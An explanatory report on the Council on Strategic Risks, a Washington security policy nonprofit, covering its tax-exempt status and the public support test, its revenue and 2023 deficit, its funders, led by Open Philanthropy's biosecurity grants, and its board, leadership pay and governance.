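# The Council on Strategic Risks: funding, board and governance

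## Legal status, finances and what CSR must disclose

The Council on Strategic Risks (CSR) is a nonpartisan security policy institute in Washington, DC, that works on climate, biological and nuclear risks and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell founded it in 2017. It grew out of the Center for Climate and Security, which they had started in 2010 and which is now one of CSR's three institutes. The other two are the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons, which deals with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the Converging Risks Lab, which studies risks that cut across fields and houses a project on climate change, nuclear affairs and security. CSR reported all three as program activities on a single tax return for 2023, so a grant to any of them is legally a grant to CSR. The nonprofit directory Intellispect reproduces the return's line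 items. It dates CSR to 2018, probably because CSR's tax exemption began in March of that year.

### What public charity status requires

CSR is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charitable, educational and scientific organizations, and its donors can deduct their gifts. To keep the exemption, CSR may not let its earnings enrich the people who run it or other insiders, and it may not campaign for or against candidates. It may try to influence legislation, but this lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. Publishing a study or briefing a defense ministry normally doesn't count as lobbying.

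An excise tax helps enforce the first condition. If a charity gives an insider more than it gets back, for instance by overpaying an executive, the insider owes the tax on the excess, and managers who knowingly approved the deal can owe a separate one. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, explained this in *Notice 2017-73* (2017), a notice on donor-advised funds. CSR's 2023 return lists no fees to outside lobbyists, but that line does not cover time that CSR's own staff may have spent on lobbying.

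CSR files as a public charity, one of the two categories of 501(c)(3) organization. The other category, private foundations, typically get their money from one family or company and face stricter rules, including a near-total ban on dealings with their main donors. To keep its status, a public charity funded by donations normally has to show that its support comes from a broad enough range of sources.

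Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), a charity adds up its support over the current tax year and the four before it. At least one-third of the total must come from government bodies, the general public and other public charities. Gifts from any one individual, company or private foundation count toward that third only up to 2% of the five-year total. Any amount above the cap is excluded from public support but still counts in the total, so a very large gift can lower the charity's percentage of public support. A donor's spouse, certain other relatives and companies that the donor controls share one cap. In an example in the instructions, the cap is $12,000, so $68,000 of the $80,000 that a foundation gave over the period is excluded from public support.

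The cap does not apply to gifts from government bodies or from charities that are themselves publicly supported, which can include the sponsors of donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, known as the sponsoring organization. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction then, and later recommends grants. The sponsoring organization owns the money and legally makes the grants.

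Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years. The cap is $200,000 per donor. Small donors, none above the cap, give $2 million in total; three private foundations give $1 million each; and one wealthy person gives $5 million, either directly or through a donor-advised fund.

| Source | Amount given | Counts as public support if the $5 million comes directly | Counts as public support if it comes through a donor-advised fund |
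|---|---|---|---|
| Small donors | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Three private foundations | $3,000,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| One wealthy donor | $5,000,000 | $200,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Total | $10,000,000 | $2,800,000 (28%) | $7,600,000 (76%) |

The charity falls short of the one-third mark in the first case and is well above it in the second, even though it has the same money and, in any ordinary sense, the same donors in both.

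If a donor earmarks money for a particular charity when giving it to an intermediary, however, the 2% cap applies. *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), a plain-language legal guide from Public Counsel, also makes this point. The IRS wrote in its 2017 notice that grants from donor-advised funds would ordinarily count in full. The donor usually picks the recipient, but that recommendation does not bind the sponsoring organization.

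The agency disliked that result, and in the same notice it said it was considering a rule under which a charity would treat a donor-advised grant as coming from the person who had funded the account. All anonymous gifts, including donor-advised grants with no named donor, would count as coming from one person. Under that rule, the second case in the table would fall back to 28%.

No such rule followed. The project stayed on the government's list of planned tax guidance until the 2024–2025 edition and then dropped off, according to the accounting firm EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025). The Treasury Department's *2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan* (2025) keeps one item on donor-advised funds, which concerns penalty taxes on improper payments from them, and leaves open whether omitted projects will return in a later plan. In a letter of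 May 2026, the Council on Foundations (2026), a membership body for grantmakers, was still looking forward to the final version of those penalty rules. The IRS instructions for 2025 returns still exempt gifts from publicly supported charities from the cap, so the table's last column shows the current treatment.

A charity can keep its public charity status even if its public support falls below one-third. If it meets the one-third mark in one year, it keeps its status through the next. With at least 10% public support, it can also qualify on its circumstances, for example by showing that it steadily seeks money from the public and that its board represents broad public interests. It may exclude from the calculation an "unusual grant", a large and unexpected gift from a disinterested donor that would otherwise endanger its status. If it still does not qualify, and fits no other category of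 public charity, it becomes a private foundation from the start of that tax year.

New charities don't have to report a public support percentage for their first five years. CSR's first reported percentage therefore appears in its return for 2022 or 2023, depending on whether its tax exemption is retroactive to its founding in 2017.

### Revenue, spending and the 2023 deficit

The main public record of CSR's finances is its Form 990, the return that US nonprofits file with the IRS each year. The figures through 2023 in the table below come from ProPublica's *Council On Strategic Risks*, a page in its database of nonprofit tax filings. The table also includes total revenue for 2024.

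| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $755,018 | $379,108 | $375,910 | $381,110 |
| 2019 | $897,013 | $593,159 | $303,854 | $684,964 |
| 2020 | $2,323,556 | $1,199,030 | $1,124,526 | $1,809,490 |
| 2021 | $4,326,697 | $2,176,627 | $2,150,070 | $3,959,560 |
| 2022 | $4,950,222 | $3,319,492 | $1,630,730 | $5,590,290 |
| 2023 | $3,742,950 | $5,267,060 | −$1,524,110 | $4,066,503 |
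| 2024 | $6,468,877 | — | — | — |

CSR started 2018 with about $5,000, calculated by subtracting that year's surplus from its closing balance. Over the next five years it took in about $5.6 million more than it spent. In 2023 revenue fell by 24% while spending rose by 59%, and CSR reported a loss of $1.52 million on its return.

Much of this pattern probably comes from the way nonprofits record grants. Under accrual accounting, a grant that a funder has firmly promised counts as revenue in the year of the promise, even if the money arrives over several years. A three-year grant of $900,000, spent evenly, would show up as a $600,000 surplus in the first year and a $300,000 deficit in each of the next two, although nothing had gone wrong. The Stimson Center, another Washington security policy institute, warns in *Funding & Finances* that its reported net assets can swing from year to year because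 it records multi-year commitments when donors make them.

CSR's balance sheet fits that account. At the end of 2023, it included $435,526 in pledges and grants that funders still owed. Nearly all of CSR's net assets were donor-restricted funds, which the giver has limited to a stated purpose or period. CSR counts this money among its net assets until it spends it on the agreed purpose. CSR also held $400,000 of deferred revenue, which it had received but could not yet count as income. The totals do not show which earlier grants paid for 2023's spending, so the timing explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

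CSR was also growing. Pay for staff other than top executives rose from $1.94 million in 2022 to $3.16 million in 2023, which accounts for well over half of the increase in spending. By then CSR had 29 employees. It spent $794,580 on outside services in the return's catch-all category and $233,280 on travel, but only $2,358 on premises, so it can hardly have rented much office space. Most of its costs were salaries, which it could not cut quickly if grants dried up. Revenue instead rose by 73% in 2024, to the highest level in the series.

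Contributions made up all of CSR's revenue in most years and 98.8% of it in 2023, when the rest came from investments and a small gain on sales of assets. The 2023 return lists no government grants and no income from services, which rules out direct government funding that year. A government could still have supported CSR indirectly by funding another nonprofit that then made a grant to CSR, since the return would include that grant among ordinary contributions.

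### What the public can and cannot see

A nonprofit must make its three most recent Form 990 returns available to anyone who asks. Each return lists every director and the pay of the chief executive and the best-paid staff. It also breaks spending down by type and shows what the organization owns and owes.

A 501(c)(3) organization must report its large contributors by name to the IRS on Schedule B, but it need not make their names and addresses public, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024). The amounts they gave are public unless an amount would identify the donor.

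Even the confidential list can name few donors. The general threshold for naming a donor is $5,000 in a year, but a charity that passes the one-third test needs to name only donors who gave more than 2% of that year's contributions. On CSR's 2023 contributions of $3,697,918, the threshold would be about $74,000. The charity also reports its percentage of public support, but it keeps the list of donors who exceeded the cap in its own files.

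There are two exceptions to donor anonymity. If an organization named contributors in its original application for tax exemption, the public can see those names, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. Private foundations must also publish their contributors' names, so a charity that lost its public charity status would have to disclose its donors.

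Anyone who wants to know who funds CSR therefore has to search the funders' records. Foundations list their grants on their tax returns, and some keep searchable databases, but these sources leave large gaps. Grantable's *The Council on Strategic Risks*, a directory page compiled from such returns, lists 28 grants from 11 funders between 2020 and 2025, worth $2.4 million in total. CSR's revenue for 2020 to 2024 alone was $21.8 million, so the directory accounts for roughly a ninth of the money at most. Returns become public late, and an automated directory can miss grants. Gifts from individuals do not appear in these returns. When a grant comes from a donor-advised fund, the tax record names the sponsoring organization as the giver, and the person who recommended the grant is not identified unless somebody chooses to publish the name.

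A charity can close these gaps by publishing more than the law requires, but no donor list, annual report or audited accounts from CSR were found. CSR paid $85,195 in accounting fees in 2023, which may have included the cost of an audit. ProPublica links to audits only for nonprofits that spent $750,000 or more of federal grant money in a single year. CSR, which had no government grants in 2023, did not meet that threshold that year.

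Two other Washington policy institutes disclose more about their funding than CSR does. In *Our Donors*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) names supporters who gave $5,000 or more in the year to September 2025, grouped into foundations and nonprofits, companies and trade associations, the US and allied governments, and individuals. Stimson publishes a financial statement, a breakdown of revenue by source and lists of donors for 2024 and earlier years. Readers can check in a few minutes whether either institute lists an arms manufacturer or a foreign government as a donor. CSR's tax return shows whether governments gave it direct grants in 2023, but not which companies or individuals gave it money.

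## Who funds the Council on Strategic Risks

CSR's largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose causes include global health, biosecurity and risks from advanced AI. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, but it recommended all its published grants to CSR under the old name. Its grants database lists six grants to CSR, totaling $12,356,072, all in the category of biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. No other funder's published grants to CSR total much more than $1 million.

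### Open Philanthropy's six grants

| Date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | $410,000 | Not stated | Mentorship and idea generation to prevent the development of biological weapons |
| November 2020 | $2,050,000 | Two years | Policy research and mentorship on preventing biological weapons and responding to weapons programs |
| September 2022 | $2,898,350 | Two years | Biosecurity fellowships and policy work |
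| May 2023 | $326,500 | Not stated | Biosecurity fellowships |
| 2024 | $141,222 | Not stated | A biosecurity fellowship |
| November 2024 | $6,530,000 | Three years | Biosecurity fellowships, policy work and general operations |

All six grants include money for fellows. CSR planned to use the first to recruit them and to hold workshops on reducing the risks from biological weapons, according to Good Ventures, the philanthropic organization of Open Philanthropy's main donors. The second was to expand the fellowship program and start a policy program. Andrew Snyder-Beattie investigated that grant for Open Philanthropy, and CSR's staff reviewed the public description of it before publication.

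The November 2020 grant was originally $780,000 over two years and now totals $2,050,000. Good Ventures' website shows both figures. A summary on Open Philanthropy's website gives $880,000, so the grant probably grew in at least two steps. Open Philanthropy last updated the amount in January 2023, after the original two years had ended. The amounts in the original descriptions of the first two grants add up to $1.19 million, a little under half of what the grants eventually came to.

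The latest grant is larger than the other five combined. It averages about $2.2 million a year, compared with $1.4 million a year for the September 2022 grant. Of the six, Open Philanthropy describes only this one as supporting general operations, and does not say how much of the money CSR may use that way. A three-year term from November 2024 would end in late 2027. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's database showed no newer grant to CSR.

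### From the donors to CSR

Most of this money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune derives largely from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. They fund most of Open Philanthropy's grants and pay its operating costs, according to its *Governance*, and both sit on its boards. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and a separate legal entity usually pays them. That entity may be Good Ventures Foundation, which is the couple's private foundation, a donor-advised fund, or one of two affiliated nonprofits.

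The CSR grants appear on the Good Ventures website, but that does not establish that Good Ventures Foundation paid them. According to Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership*, the site also presents grants from a donor-advised fund called the Open Philanthropy Project fund. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a California public charity that manages such accounts for many donors, holds that fund.

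There are two reasons to think the money came through the community foundation. The first is an older statement by Open Philanthropy that it typically directed its recommendations to this fund, and that most of the fund's money came from Tuna and Moskovitz. The statement is preserved in LittleSis' *Open Philanthropy Project and Silicon Valley Community Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship*, an entry in a database of links between organizations.

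The second is a matching amount. The nonprofit directory Cause IQ lists $6.7 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among CSR's funding, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Council on Strategic Risks - Cause IQ*. Open Philanthropy's two 2024 grants total $6,671,222, which rounds to the same figure. Another directory page, Impala's *The Council on Strategic Risks*, lists CSR's largest 2024 grant as more than $6.7 million. If that figure wasn't rounded up, the community foundation gave CSR at least $29,000 beyond the two grants, perhaps on behalf of another account holder.

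The match is an inference. The community foundation's tax return would show the exact sum, but probably not the account it came from. If the inference is right, Tuna and Moskovitz paid into the fund, Open Philanthropy recommended the grants, and the community foundation was the legal grantmaker to CSR. It is less certain who paid the four earlier grants, although the older statement suggests the same route.

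The route affects CSR's public support percentage. Under the 2% cap, only about $436,000 from Good Ventures Foundation would count as public support, based on CSR's revenue for 2020 to 2024, whereas money from the community foundation can count in full.

### Open Philanthropy's share of revenue

CSR's revenue from 2020 to 2024 was $21,812,302. Open Philanthropy's six grants equal 57% of that, but this overstates its share. The November 2024 grant is larger than the $6,335,358 CSR booked in contributions from all donors that year, so at least some of it must belong to later years. CSR's accounts do not show how much, so the share can only be given as a range.

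| Portion of the $6.53 million grant booked in 2024 | Open Philanthropy money, 2020–2024 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,826,072 | 27% |
| One-third, matching the three-year term | $8,002,739 | 37% |
| As much as CSR's 2024 contributions allow | $12,020,208 | 55% |

All three rows assume that CSR had booked the five earlier grants in full by the end of 2024. This is fairly safe for the large grants, whose stated terms had expired by then. If CSR booked part of the two small fellowship grants in 2025, the lowest figure would drop slightly.

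The share is unlikely to be at either end of the range. It would be as low as 27% only if other donors gave about $6.2 million in 2024, compared with around $3.4 million in 2023, if CSR booked the May 2023 grant that year. It would be 55% only if no one else gave anything in 2024, but funders' tax returns show at least $156,544 in other grants to CSR that year. The middle row is only an illustration, but it is closer to the share you would expect from CSR's 2023 income.

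Open Philanthropy's share was probably much higher in some years than in others. If CSR booked the whole September 2022 grant when Open Philanthropy awarded it, that grant alone made up 59% of 2022 revenue. Half of it, about $1.45 million, would then have been available to spend in each of the next two years without counting as new income. That is close to the $1.52 million deficit CSR reported in 2023, which supports the explanation that the deficit came largely from the timing of grants.

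According to an automated summary on Impala's page, CSR does not rely on any single funder for half or more of its revenue. That may be true over several years, but the same page lists 2024 revenue of $6.5 million and a largest grant of more than $6.7 million, with no explanation of how the two figures fit together.

### Climate, food and ecology

CSR's other funders give smaller amounts, mostly for climate or nuclear work. In the table below, the entries for Gates, MacArthur and Carnegie grants come from the funders' own databases, and the rest come from Grantable's compilation of tax returns.

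| Funder | Field | Years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | Climate | 2025 | $1,000,000 | Food systems, climate change and security |
| MacArthur Foundation | Nuclear | 2018–2021 | $998,592 | Nuclear energy, climate and arms control |
| V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation | Ecology | 2021–2023 | $825,000 | A plan of action for ecological security |
| Environmental Defense Fund | Climate | 2020–2024 | $440,000 | Climate resilience; political and government affairs |
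| Henry M. Jackson Foundation and Endowment | Climate | 2020–2024 | $250,000 | Climate security projects, then operating support |
| Woodwell Climate Research Center | Climate | 2021–2024 | $123,180 | Scientific research |
| Arsenault family | Nuclear | 2021–2022 | $100,000 | Preventing nuclear weapons systems |
| Breakthrough Energy Foundation | Climate | 2022 | $50,000 | National security voices for clean energy |
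| Carnegie Corporation of New York | Nuclear | 2020, 2025 | Not stated | Arms control; the Outer Space Treaty |

The most recent of the climate grants is from the Gates Foundation, which committed the money in April 2025 for 23 months, according to its grants database entry, *The Center for Climate and Security* (2025). The foundation named the Center for Climate and Security as the recipient, though the legal grantee is CSR. The grant is for research and foresight exercises. The foundation classes it as agricultural development and lists Africa as the region served.

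The Gates grant is for work similar to what the center was already doing. In 2023 the center launched Feeding Resilience, a project on food, climate and national security, partly in response to the food crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Sikorsky and Fritzhand in *Feeding Resilience*. The grant may have extended that project, but the foundation does not mention the project by name.

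V. Kann Rasmussen, an environmental grantmaker, made three yearly payments of $275,000 for ecological security, a total of $825,000. CSR gave a higher figure, close to $1 million, in the Center for Climate & Security's 2021 press release *The Council on Strategic Risks Significantly Expands Its Ecological Security Program*. The directory may be missing a payment. The program, part of the Converging Risks Lab, studies how biodiversity loss and other ecological damage affect security.

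The Natural Security Campaign has also backed that program. It made possible the lab's report on the loss of nature as a threat to US security, according to *Top Security Experts Identify Ecological Disruption as a Major Security Threat*, a Wildlife Conservation Society release that gives no amount.

The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, gave CSR between $65,000 and $100,000 in each of the five years. On its tax returns, it labeled the 2020 grant "Political Affairs" and the 2023 grant "Public and Government Affairs (US)", and stated no purpose for two of the others. The labels may refer to the departments that made the grants, and they do not show that CSR lobbied with the money.

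Either the Henry M. Jackson Foundation or the Henry M. Jackson Endowment gave CSR $50,000 every year from 2020 to 2024. Grantable lists them as separate funders, which makes the yearly pattern easy to miss. The first two grants were for specific work, including a climate security plan for the United States. From 2022, the money supported the general costs of the Center for Climate and Security. The center could spend it flexibly, but CSR could not move it to nuclear or biological work.

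Woodwell is a research institute, and its payments of $60,000, $34,136 and $29,044 look more like CSR's share of joint project costs than ordinary donations. Breakthrough Energy, which gave $50,000 in 2022, is a clean energy organization that Bill Gates founded.

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear energy

The MacArthur Foundation, a large private foundation in Chicago, has supported CSR almost from the start. In 2018 it gave CSR $380,000 over two years and four months for a working group on climate, nuclear and security affairs, according to its grants database. It had previously funded the project at another nonprofit, the Sustainable Markets Foundation, before the project moved to CSR.

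A second MacArthur grant that year, of $18,592, paid for CSR's experts to travel to The Hague and meet policymakers from NATO countries. MacArthur hoped the trip would strengthen the case for eliminating nuclear-armed cruise missiles. The two grants together equal 53% of CSR's 2018 revenue. If CSR recorded both in full that year, MacArthur provided more than half of its income before Open Philanthropy had given it anything.

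MacArthur made its third and largest grant in 2021, giving $600,000 over two years and nine months. The grant supported work on US leadership in the safety and security of nuclear energy, and on keeping civilian nuclear programs from contributing to the spread of weapons. MacArthur connected the two subjects because many countries see nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. Grantable lists the award as two grants, $400,000 in 2022 and $200,000 in 2023, evidently because it counts each year's payment separately.

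The Arsenault family's giving was smaller: $25,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022.

Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large private foundation, has funded two nuclear projects at CSR. The first began in September 2020 and ran for 20 months, according to Carnegie's database. Several arms control agreements had ended or were close to expiring, and CSR proposed to identify the nuclear delivery vehicles and deterrence practices that carried the highest risk, then look for practical steps to reduce those risks, including ways to verify compliance.

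The second grant, dated December 11, 2025, is a one-time award for 12 months. It funds work on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no system for checking that satellites do not carry them. CSR, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Secure World Foundation plan a series of meetings among nuclear verification experts, space specialists, diplomats and companies. They want to find ways to verify the ban and then make recommendations to governments and the United Nations.

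The award came from a call for proposals by the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, in which Carnegie Corporation of New York and other funders support projects. The award totals $487,000, according to Carnegie. Carnegie's database does not list how much Carnegie contributed, and it is unclear how much of the total goes to the two partners.

### Unconfirmed and minor gifts

Impala also lists three funders for 2025 without amounts. One is Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker. If the listing is correct, CSR has an institutional source of biosecurity money besides Open Philanthropy, but no record from Sentinel Bio turned up to confirm it. Another is TisBest Philanthropy, a charity that sells gift cards whose recipients choose where to donate, so a card recipient may have chosen CSR.

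The third is a director's family foundation, the Gilbert and J. Dorothy Palay Family Foundation, which had given CSR small sums before. Grantable also lists $7,500 in 2024 from Vanguard Charitable, a sponsor of donor-advised funds, and $5,400 in 2022 from the Morton H. Meyerson Family Foundation.

### Why a directory names the wrong largest funder

Open Philanthropy's published grants to CSR total 15 times the $825,000 recorded from V. Kann Rasmussen, which Grantable identifies as CSR's largest recorded funder. Open Philanthropy's first two grants, made before V. Kann Rasmussen's earliest recorded payment, exceed that $825,000 even at their original amounts.

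The error arises because Grantable relies on the payers' tax returns, and Open Philanthropy usually recommends grants that another entity pays. Grantable lists neither the Silicon Valley Community Foundation nor Good Ventures Foundation among CSR's funders. The delay in publishing returns might explain why the 2024 grants are missing, but not why the 2020 and 2022 grants are. The problem isn't specific to donor-advised funds, since Grantable lists the small gift from Vanguard Charitable. Grantable also omits Carnegie's 2020 grant.

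Cause IQ avoids this mistake because it includes the community foundation's $6.7 million. But a reader who knew only the foundation's name could easily think the money came from a local charity or from many small donors. The reader would have to compare the amount with Open Philanthropy's database to connect it to Tuna and Moskovitz.

Even combined, the two sets of records leave much of CSR's money untraced. Grantable's list includes about $2.4 million for 2020 to 2024. Adding Open Philanthropy's grants leaves between $7.5 million and $13.6 million, or roughly 35% to 62% of revenue, without an identified source. The range reflects uncertainty about when CSR booked the last Open Philanthropy grant. Carnegie's 2020 grant and any missing payment from V. Kann Rasmussen would account for a little of the untraced money. The rest could have come from individuals, from other donor-advised funds or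 from foundations whose returns the directory missed.

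## The board, the chief executive and the management

Funders choose which of CSR's projects to pay for, but CSR's board of directors is legally responsible for the organization and its money. A US nonprofit has no owners, so the board, rather than shareholders, holds its managers to account. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also approves the budget and oversees the accounts, but leaves daily management to the staff.

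Directors have a duty of care, which means they must inform themselves and use reasonable judgment. They also have a duty of loyalty, so a director who stands to gain from a decision should disclose the interest and normally not vote on it. The board must keep the organization to its charitable purpose. CSR is a Washington, DC, corporation, so the district's attorney general can take it to court for serious breaches.

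An advisory board has none of these powers, so it cannot hire the chief executive or approve CSR's budget. Its members lend expertise and a respected name. The Center for Climate and Security has had an advisory board since before CSR existed. In 2012 it recruited a foundation officer, two academics and an employee of the US Army Corps of Engineers, according to the center's *The Center Has Four New Advisory Board Members* (2012). The two boards are easy to confuse because some people have served on both. Marcus King, who joined the advisory board in 2012 while at George Washington University, is now vice chair of CSR's governing board.

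### Who governs CSR

In May 2026 CSR listed 14 directors. Sherri Goodman is the founding chair, King is vice chair and secretary, and Charlie Petty is treasurer. CSR's 2023 return lists 11 directors, not including Petty, so he and at least two others have joined since.

The table below shows earlier changes, based on the names and titles that ProPublica extracts from CSR's returns.

| Return | Joined | Left |
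|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Sherri Goodman, Marcus King, Robert Barnes, Alice Hill, Janne Nolan, Christine Parthemore, Ann Phillips, David Titley | — |
| 2019 | — | — |
| 2020 | Deborah Gordon, Rachel Jacobson, Robert Palay, Rajeev Surati | Nolan; Parthemore, who became chief executive |
| 2021 | Rose Gottemoeller, Daniel Poneman | Hill, Titley |
| 2022 | John Cruden, Glenn Prickett, Janet Wu | Jacobson, Phillips |
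| 2023 | — | — |

Only Goodman, King and Barnes appear as directors in every year from 2018 to 2023. The early board included Barnes, a retired Army brigadier general, and Phillips and Titley, both retired Navy rear admirals. By 2023 only Barnes remained of the three, and several newer directors had held senior civilian posts in government.

Goodman was the Pentagon's first deputy undersecretary for environmental security, from 1993 to 2001, and coined the phrase "threat multiplier" for the effect of climate change on security, according to IMCCS's *The Honorable Sherri Goodman*. Gottemoeller was the chief US negotiator of the New START nuclear arms treaty with Russia and later NATO's deputy secretary general. Poneman was deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014 and then ran Centrus Energy, a nuclear fuel supplier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes Four New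 Board Directors*.

Cruden had led the Justice Department's environment division and was at the law firm Beveridge & Diamond when he joined the board, as the firm announced in *John Cruden Named to Council on Strategic Risks Board of Directors*. Palay is almost certainly the Robert J. Palay who co-founded and ran the stem cell company Cellular Dynamics International.

CSR's returns from 2018 to 2023 do not list as directors Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who fund most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so neither had a vote on its board in those years. Open Philanthropy, CSR's largest known funder, could still influence it through the terms of its grants.

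Most directors spend little time on the job. In 2023 CSR reported five hours a week for Goodman, King and Barnes and one hour for Palay, Surati and Gordon, according to Intellispect. These are the organization's own estimates. One hour a week is enough to read board papers and attend meetings but not to supervise staff closely, so the board would depend heavily on the chief executive for information.

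### When staff left the board

At first, CSR paid some of the people who oversaw it. In 2018 and 2019 its entire wage bill went to Parthemore, Goodman, and the co-chief executives, Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell. Parthemore was treasurer in 2018, when CSR paid her $16,500, and a director in 2019, when it paid her $39,865. Such overlap is common in a new organization with a few hundred thousand dollars a year, but it weakens oversight because the treasurer has to oversee her own pay. By the 2019 return, King, whom CSR did not pay, had taken over as treasurer.

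The overlap largely ended in 2020. The returns for 2020 through 2023 list Parthemore only as chief executive, and CSR paid none of the people listed as directors in those years. A chief executive can hold a board seat without the title of director, so the titles alone don't show whether Parthemore kept a vote.

The 2023 return lists Erin Sikorsky as "program director" and Femia as "research director", but these were staff positions, not board seats. According to Lucido, a database of nonprofit pay, CSR classed its research director as a former officer, director or trustee, which fits Femia's earlier role as co-chief executive.

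### Two changes of chief executive

Femia and Werrell ran CSR together until January 2020, when Parthemore succeeded them. She had been a founding board member and already directed the Nolan Center, according to the Center for Climate and Security's *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks*. Earlier she had advised the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, and had worked on removing Syria's chemical weapons. The founders stayed on as directors of research across all three institutes.

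Mallory Stewart became chief executive in January 2026. The board promoted her from executive vice president, a post recorded in Sandia National Laboratories' *Mallory Stewart*. From April 2022 to January 2025 she was the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control and deterrence. She had also been the lead US lawyer on the 2013 agreement with Russia to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, an effort Parthemore worked on at the Pentagon. Stewart is also a senior fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), according to UNIDIR's *Mallory Stewart*.

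Stewart manages the directors of the institutes through the vice president of programs and chief operating officer. Parthemore still directs the Nolan Center, so she now works under her successor. CSR has kept its outgoing leaders on staff at both handovers. This preserves their expertise and relationships with funders, but it can also make it harder for a new chief executive to change or close a program that a predecessor built. The board would have to back the new leader if the two disagreed.

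The board exercises its authority over the institutes through the chief executive. An institute director can plan research and manage a team, but the institutes have no separate governing boards to appeal to. The Center for Climate and Security's advisory board could object to a decision, but CSR would have no legal duty to follow its advice.

### The chief executive's pay

The figures below are the pay CSR reported for its chief executives. They exclude other compensation, such as benefits, which ranged from $14,145 to $20,496 a year for Parthemore from 2021 to 2023.

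| Year | Chief executive | Pay | Share of CSR's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Femia and Werrell | $100,000 combined | 26% |
| 2019 | Femia and Werrell | $159,865 combined | 27% |
| 2020 | Parthemore | $120,000 | 10% |
| 2021 | Parthemore | $129,000 | 6% |
| 2022 | Parthemore | $156,750 | 5% |
| 2023 | Parthemore | $235,205 | 4% |
| 2024 | Parthemore | $265,085 | — |

Parthemore's pay more than doubled in four years. The largest rise, 50%, came in 2023, when CSR reported its $1.52 million deficit. The raise probably looks worse than it was, because much of the deficit seems to have come from the timing of grants. CSR was also far larger than when she took over, and its spending in 2023 was more than four times its 2020 level. In 2022 she still earned slightly less than the two founders combined had in 2019.

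Lucido compares her 2023 total pay of about $249,000 with the highest pay at five nonprofits it considers similar. The Center for Public Integrity paid $335,000 and the Center for Renewing America paid $314,000, while the other three paid between $186,000 and $224,000. These organizations do quite different work from CSR, so the comparison is weak evidence that her pay was fair, but it doesn't suggest that her pay was unusually high.

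The salaries below hers were fairly close together. In 2023 CSR paid deputy director John Moulton $176,613, Sikorsky $174,000, chief operating officer Catherine Dill $166,073, Femia $150,000 and senior fellow Andrew Weber $145,875. Together with Parthemore, they earned about $1.05 million, a fifth of CSR's spending that year.

### Transactions with insiders

CSR's returns for 2018, 2019 and 2020 carry a flag that ProPublica labels "Reported conflict of interest transactions". The transactions may be less serious than the label suggests. According to ProPublica's page on another charity, *Child Safety Network Inc*, the flag covers loans, grants and business dealings with interested parties, who can include officers, key employees, their relatives and companies they control. A charity could get the same flag for renting a room from a director at a fair price or for lending its chief executive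 money.

The details belong on Schedule L, an attachment to Form 990. The schedule also covers overpayments to insiders, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. ProPublica's flag does not distinguish between these types of transaction or identify the people or amounts involved. It shows that CSR disclosed something in each of the three years, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

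CSR's payments to its chair are not a good explanation for the flag. It paid Goodman $9,663 in 2018 and $7,874 in 2019, and nothing in the four later years for which ProPublica gives figures. The flag also appears in 2020, when she received no pay, so her pay cannot explain it in all three years. In addition, charities generally don't have to repeat on Schedule L the pay they already report for officers and directors.

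The payments were small. If Goodman worked five hours a week in 2018, as CSR reported for her in 2023, she earned about $37 an hour. A charity may pay a director a reasonable amount for real work, although most directors of US charities are unpaid.

The flag is absent from 2021 on, which suggests that any dealings CSR had with insiders were too small to report. Its balance sheet at the end of 2023 shows no loans to or from officers and directors.

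### The Palay foundation's gifts

Robert Palay had joined the board by 2020. His family's foundation, the Gilbert and J. Dorothy Palay Family Foundation, gave CSR $5,000 a year from 2021 to 2024 and $10,000 in 2025, a total of $30,000, according to Grantable.

The evidence for the connection goes beyond a shared surname. Intellispect's *Gilbert & J Dorothy Palay Family Foundation Ltd* lists Thomas M. Palay as the foundation's president and Robert J. Palay as its treasurer in the year to June 2024. Cellular Dynamics International's *Form 10-K/A* for 2014 identifies two men with the same names as brothers and founders of the company, which, like the foundation, was based in Madison, Wisconsin.

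CSR's director is very likely the same Robert J. Palay, though this is an inference from the foundation's gifts. Grantable's *Gilbert & J Dorothy Palay Family* lists only 19 grants by the foundation in 2025, many of them to Jewish organizations, universities and health charities. A Washington security institute is an odd choice for the foundation without a personal connection.

Many nonprofits encourage or expect their directors to donate, and gifts like these don't enrich the director. The foundation's $20,000 from 2021 to 2024 was about 0.1% of CSR's revenue in those years, too little to give Palay any financial influence over the organization.

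### The chair's other roles

Goodman is also secretary general of the International Military Council on Climate and Security (IMCCS), a network of senior military leaders and security experts. Femia and Werrell founded the network, which launched in The Hague in February 2019. CSR's Center for Climate and Security administers it with three European research institutes, according to IMCCS's *About* page. Goodman and the chair, retired general Tom Middendorp, jointly lead the IMCCS executive committee, where she represents CSR's climate center.

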